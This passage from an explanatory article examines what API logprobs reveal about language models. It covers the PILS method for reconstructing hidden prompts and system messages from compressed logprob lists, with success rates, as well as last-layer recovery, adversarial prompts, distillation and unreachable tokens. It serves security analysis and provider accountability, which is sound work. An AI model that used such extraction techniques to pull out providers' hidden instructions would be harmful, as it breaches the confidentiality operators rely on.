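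A more basic obstacle is that the ellipsoid check needs logprobs for at least d tokens, which providers have made harder to get. With only the top 20, a verifier can sometimes show that an output came from a different model but can't confirm that it came from the right one. A provider can also erase the signature by altering the outputs. The ellipsoid is therefore useful only to providers who want outsiders to be able to check their models.

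### Recovering hidden prompts

Many companies build products by putting hidden instructions, called a system message, before the user's text. Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess hidden prompts from the full list of logprobs for the first token of the answer. Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), uses the softmax bottleneck to include the logprobs for many more tokens of the answer.

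PILS takes d + 1 logprobs at each position, which normally contain all the information in the full list, and subtracts one of them from each of the other d. In the toy model, after prompt 1, token 2 scores 1 more than token 1 and token 3 scores 2 more, and these differences determine the hidden vector, (1, 2). An attacker who doesn't know W can use the differences as they are, because they equal the hidden vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. For Llama 2 7B, this compresses each list from 32,000 numbers to 4,096 without losing information.

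Nazir and colleagues trained a language model on two million prompts to reconstruct the original prompt from the compressed lists. The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat word for word. O2P, another method, uses only the text of the answers.

| Method | Prompts similar to the training data | Coding prompts | Conversations from Anthropic's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
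| Morris and colleagues | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| The same, tuned for Llama 2 Chat | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| O2P | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, one position | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 64 positions | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The increase from 17% to 60% in the paper's abstract is the improvement over O2P on coding prompts. The increase over the better version of Morris and colleagues' method is from 8.2% to 60.5%.

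With one position, PILS does about as well as the original method, as expected, since both have the same information. PILS does better when it uses more positions, which compression makes practical. Later parts of an answer often repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt that the first token doesn't reveal. In one example, the word "fear" in the answer let PILS recover "afraid" in the prompt.

PILS is much worse at recovering system messages, its main practical target, than prompts similar to its training data. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 100, was 79 on those prompts but only 8 and 11 on two collections of system messages. The researchers think this is because companies train chat models not to reveal their system messages.

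The method also transfers poorly between models. When Nazir and colleagues trained it on Llama 2 7B and used it on Mistral 7B without further training, it did considerably worse than O2P. An attacker would therefore probably have to train it on the target model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would mean collecting about 147 billion logprobs, from two million prompts with 16 positions each and 4,600 logprobs per position. The experiments with PILS used only Llama and Mistral models, which anyone can run. They show that logprobs can reveal ordinary prompts, but the danger to the hidden instructions of commercial products is still mostly theoretical.

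### Adversarial attacks, imitation and unreachable tokens

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues suggest that knowing the last layer might improve other attacks, but leave this to future work. One possibility is the search for adversarial prompts, which make a model produce text that its developers tried to prevent. Knowing the image reduces the number of queries needed to collect a full list of logprobs, which might help a search that compares many possible outputs for the same prompt. But the search by Hayase and colleagues scored one chosen string at a time, and measuring that string's few tokens directly takes fewer queries than collecting full lists.

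An attacker could also use W to calculate how a change in the hidden vector would affect the output. This doesn't help the attacker find a prompt that causes the change, because a prompt's effect on the hidden vector depends on the earlier layers, which remain secret. There is no published evidence that a recovered last layer has made an adversarial attack on a commercial model more successful.

There is almost as little evidence on imitation. Full distributions give a student model more information than text alone, so getting them more cheaply should help someone training a copy. That person could also start with the recovered last layer, but the layer works only with hidden vectors in the right coordinates, which the student would have to learn to produce from scratch. Neither group trained a copy of a commercial model this way, so it is unknown whether the result would be better than ordinary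 distillation.

The image can also reveal tokens that the model can never rank first, such as token 1 in the toy model. This happens when a token's row in W lies inside the shape formed by the other tokens' rows, because some other token then always scores at least as high. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the image is enough to find such tokens, which researchers previously thought required W itself. Multiplying W by an unknown invertible matrix changes the rows, but a row inside the shape stays inside. In the matrix recovered from prompts 1 and 2, the rows for tokens 1, 2 and 4 are (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 5), and token 1's row is still halfway between the other two.

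A customer could use such a token to provoke odd behaviour. For example, a model asked to repeat the token at temperature 0 would have to answer with something else. Finlayson and colleagues didn't look for these tokens in a commercial model, and earlier work found that they are rare in real models.

Their earlier method for avoiding errors caused by the softmax bottleneck requires the image, so they think recovering it would also let customers use that method on commercial models. They didn't test this either.

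### Vulnerability or feature?

Both groups of 2024 agree that learning the last layer does little immediate damage. They disagree about what providers should do.

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a vulnerability because it shows that a company's secrets are less safe than it assumed. Earlier attacks that recovered exact weights worked only on small networks of a simple type. This attack was the first to extract precise information from a deployed transformer, and it relied on two API parameters that seemed harmless. A company that waits for someone to turn such a leak into a serious attack may find out too late, and its engineers can learn from the mistake even if no serious attack follows.

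The best argument for keeping the leak is that customers depend on models they can't inspect. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the image lets customers check a model without the provider's cooperation and without learning all its weights. A provider could benefit too, because customers have more reason to trust a service they can check.

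The disagreement depends partly on whether the leak will lead to worse attacks. Nobody has extended it to the deeper layers of a commercial model, which supports Finlayson and colleagues. But their later research weakens their argument about prompts. In 2024, they wrote that more efficient prompt recovery was unlikely to do harm. A year later, all three helped develop PILS, which they called an important security consideration for providers.

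It also depends on whether customers need the leak to hold providers to account. The evidence now weighs against Finlayson and colleagues' view that they do. In 2024, the alternatives for detecting small changes were expensive. Now a customer can monitor a model for less than a dollar a year using ordinary logprobs, or for a few dollars using only text. The image would still help explain what kind of change occurred, but no one has published a case of using it to catch a provider.

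This makes OpenAI's fix of March 2024 easier to defend than it was at the time. The API still returned the ordinary top logprobs, which are all the cheapest monitoring method needs, so customers lost little of their ability to detect changes. They lose more when providers remove logprobs entirely, as they have for many newer models. Border inputs can partly make up for this, but the method needs the first token the model generates. It failed on two endpoints where the model's reasoning was hidden, so a model is much harder for customers to check when both its logprobs and its reasoning are hidden.
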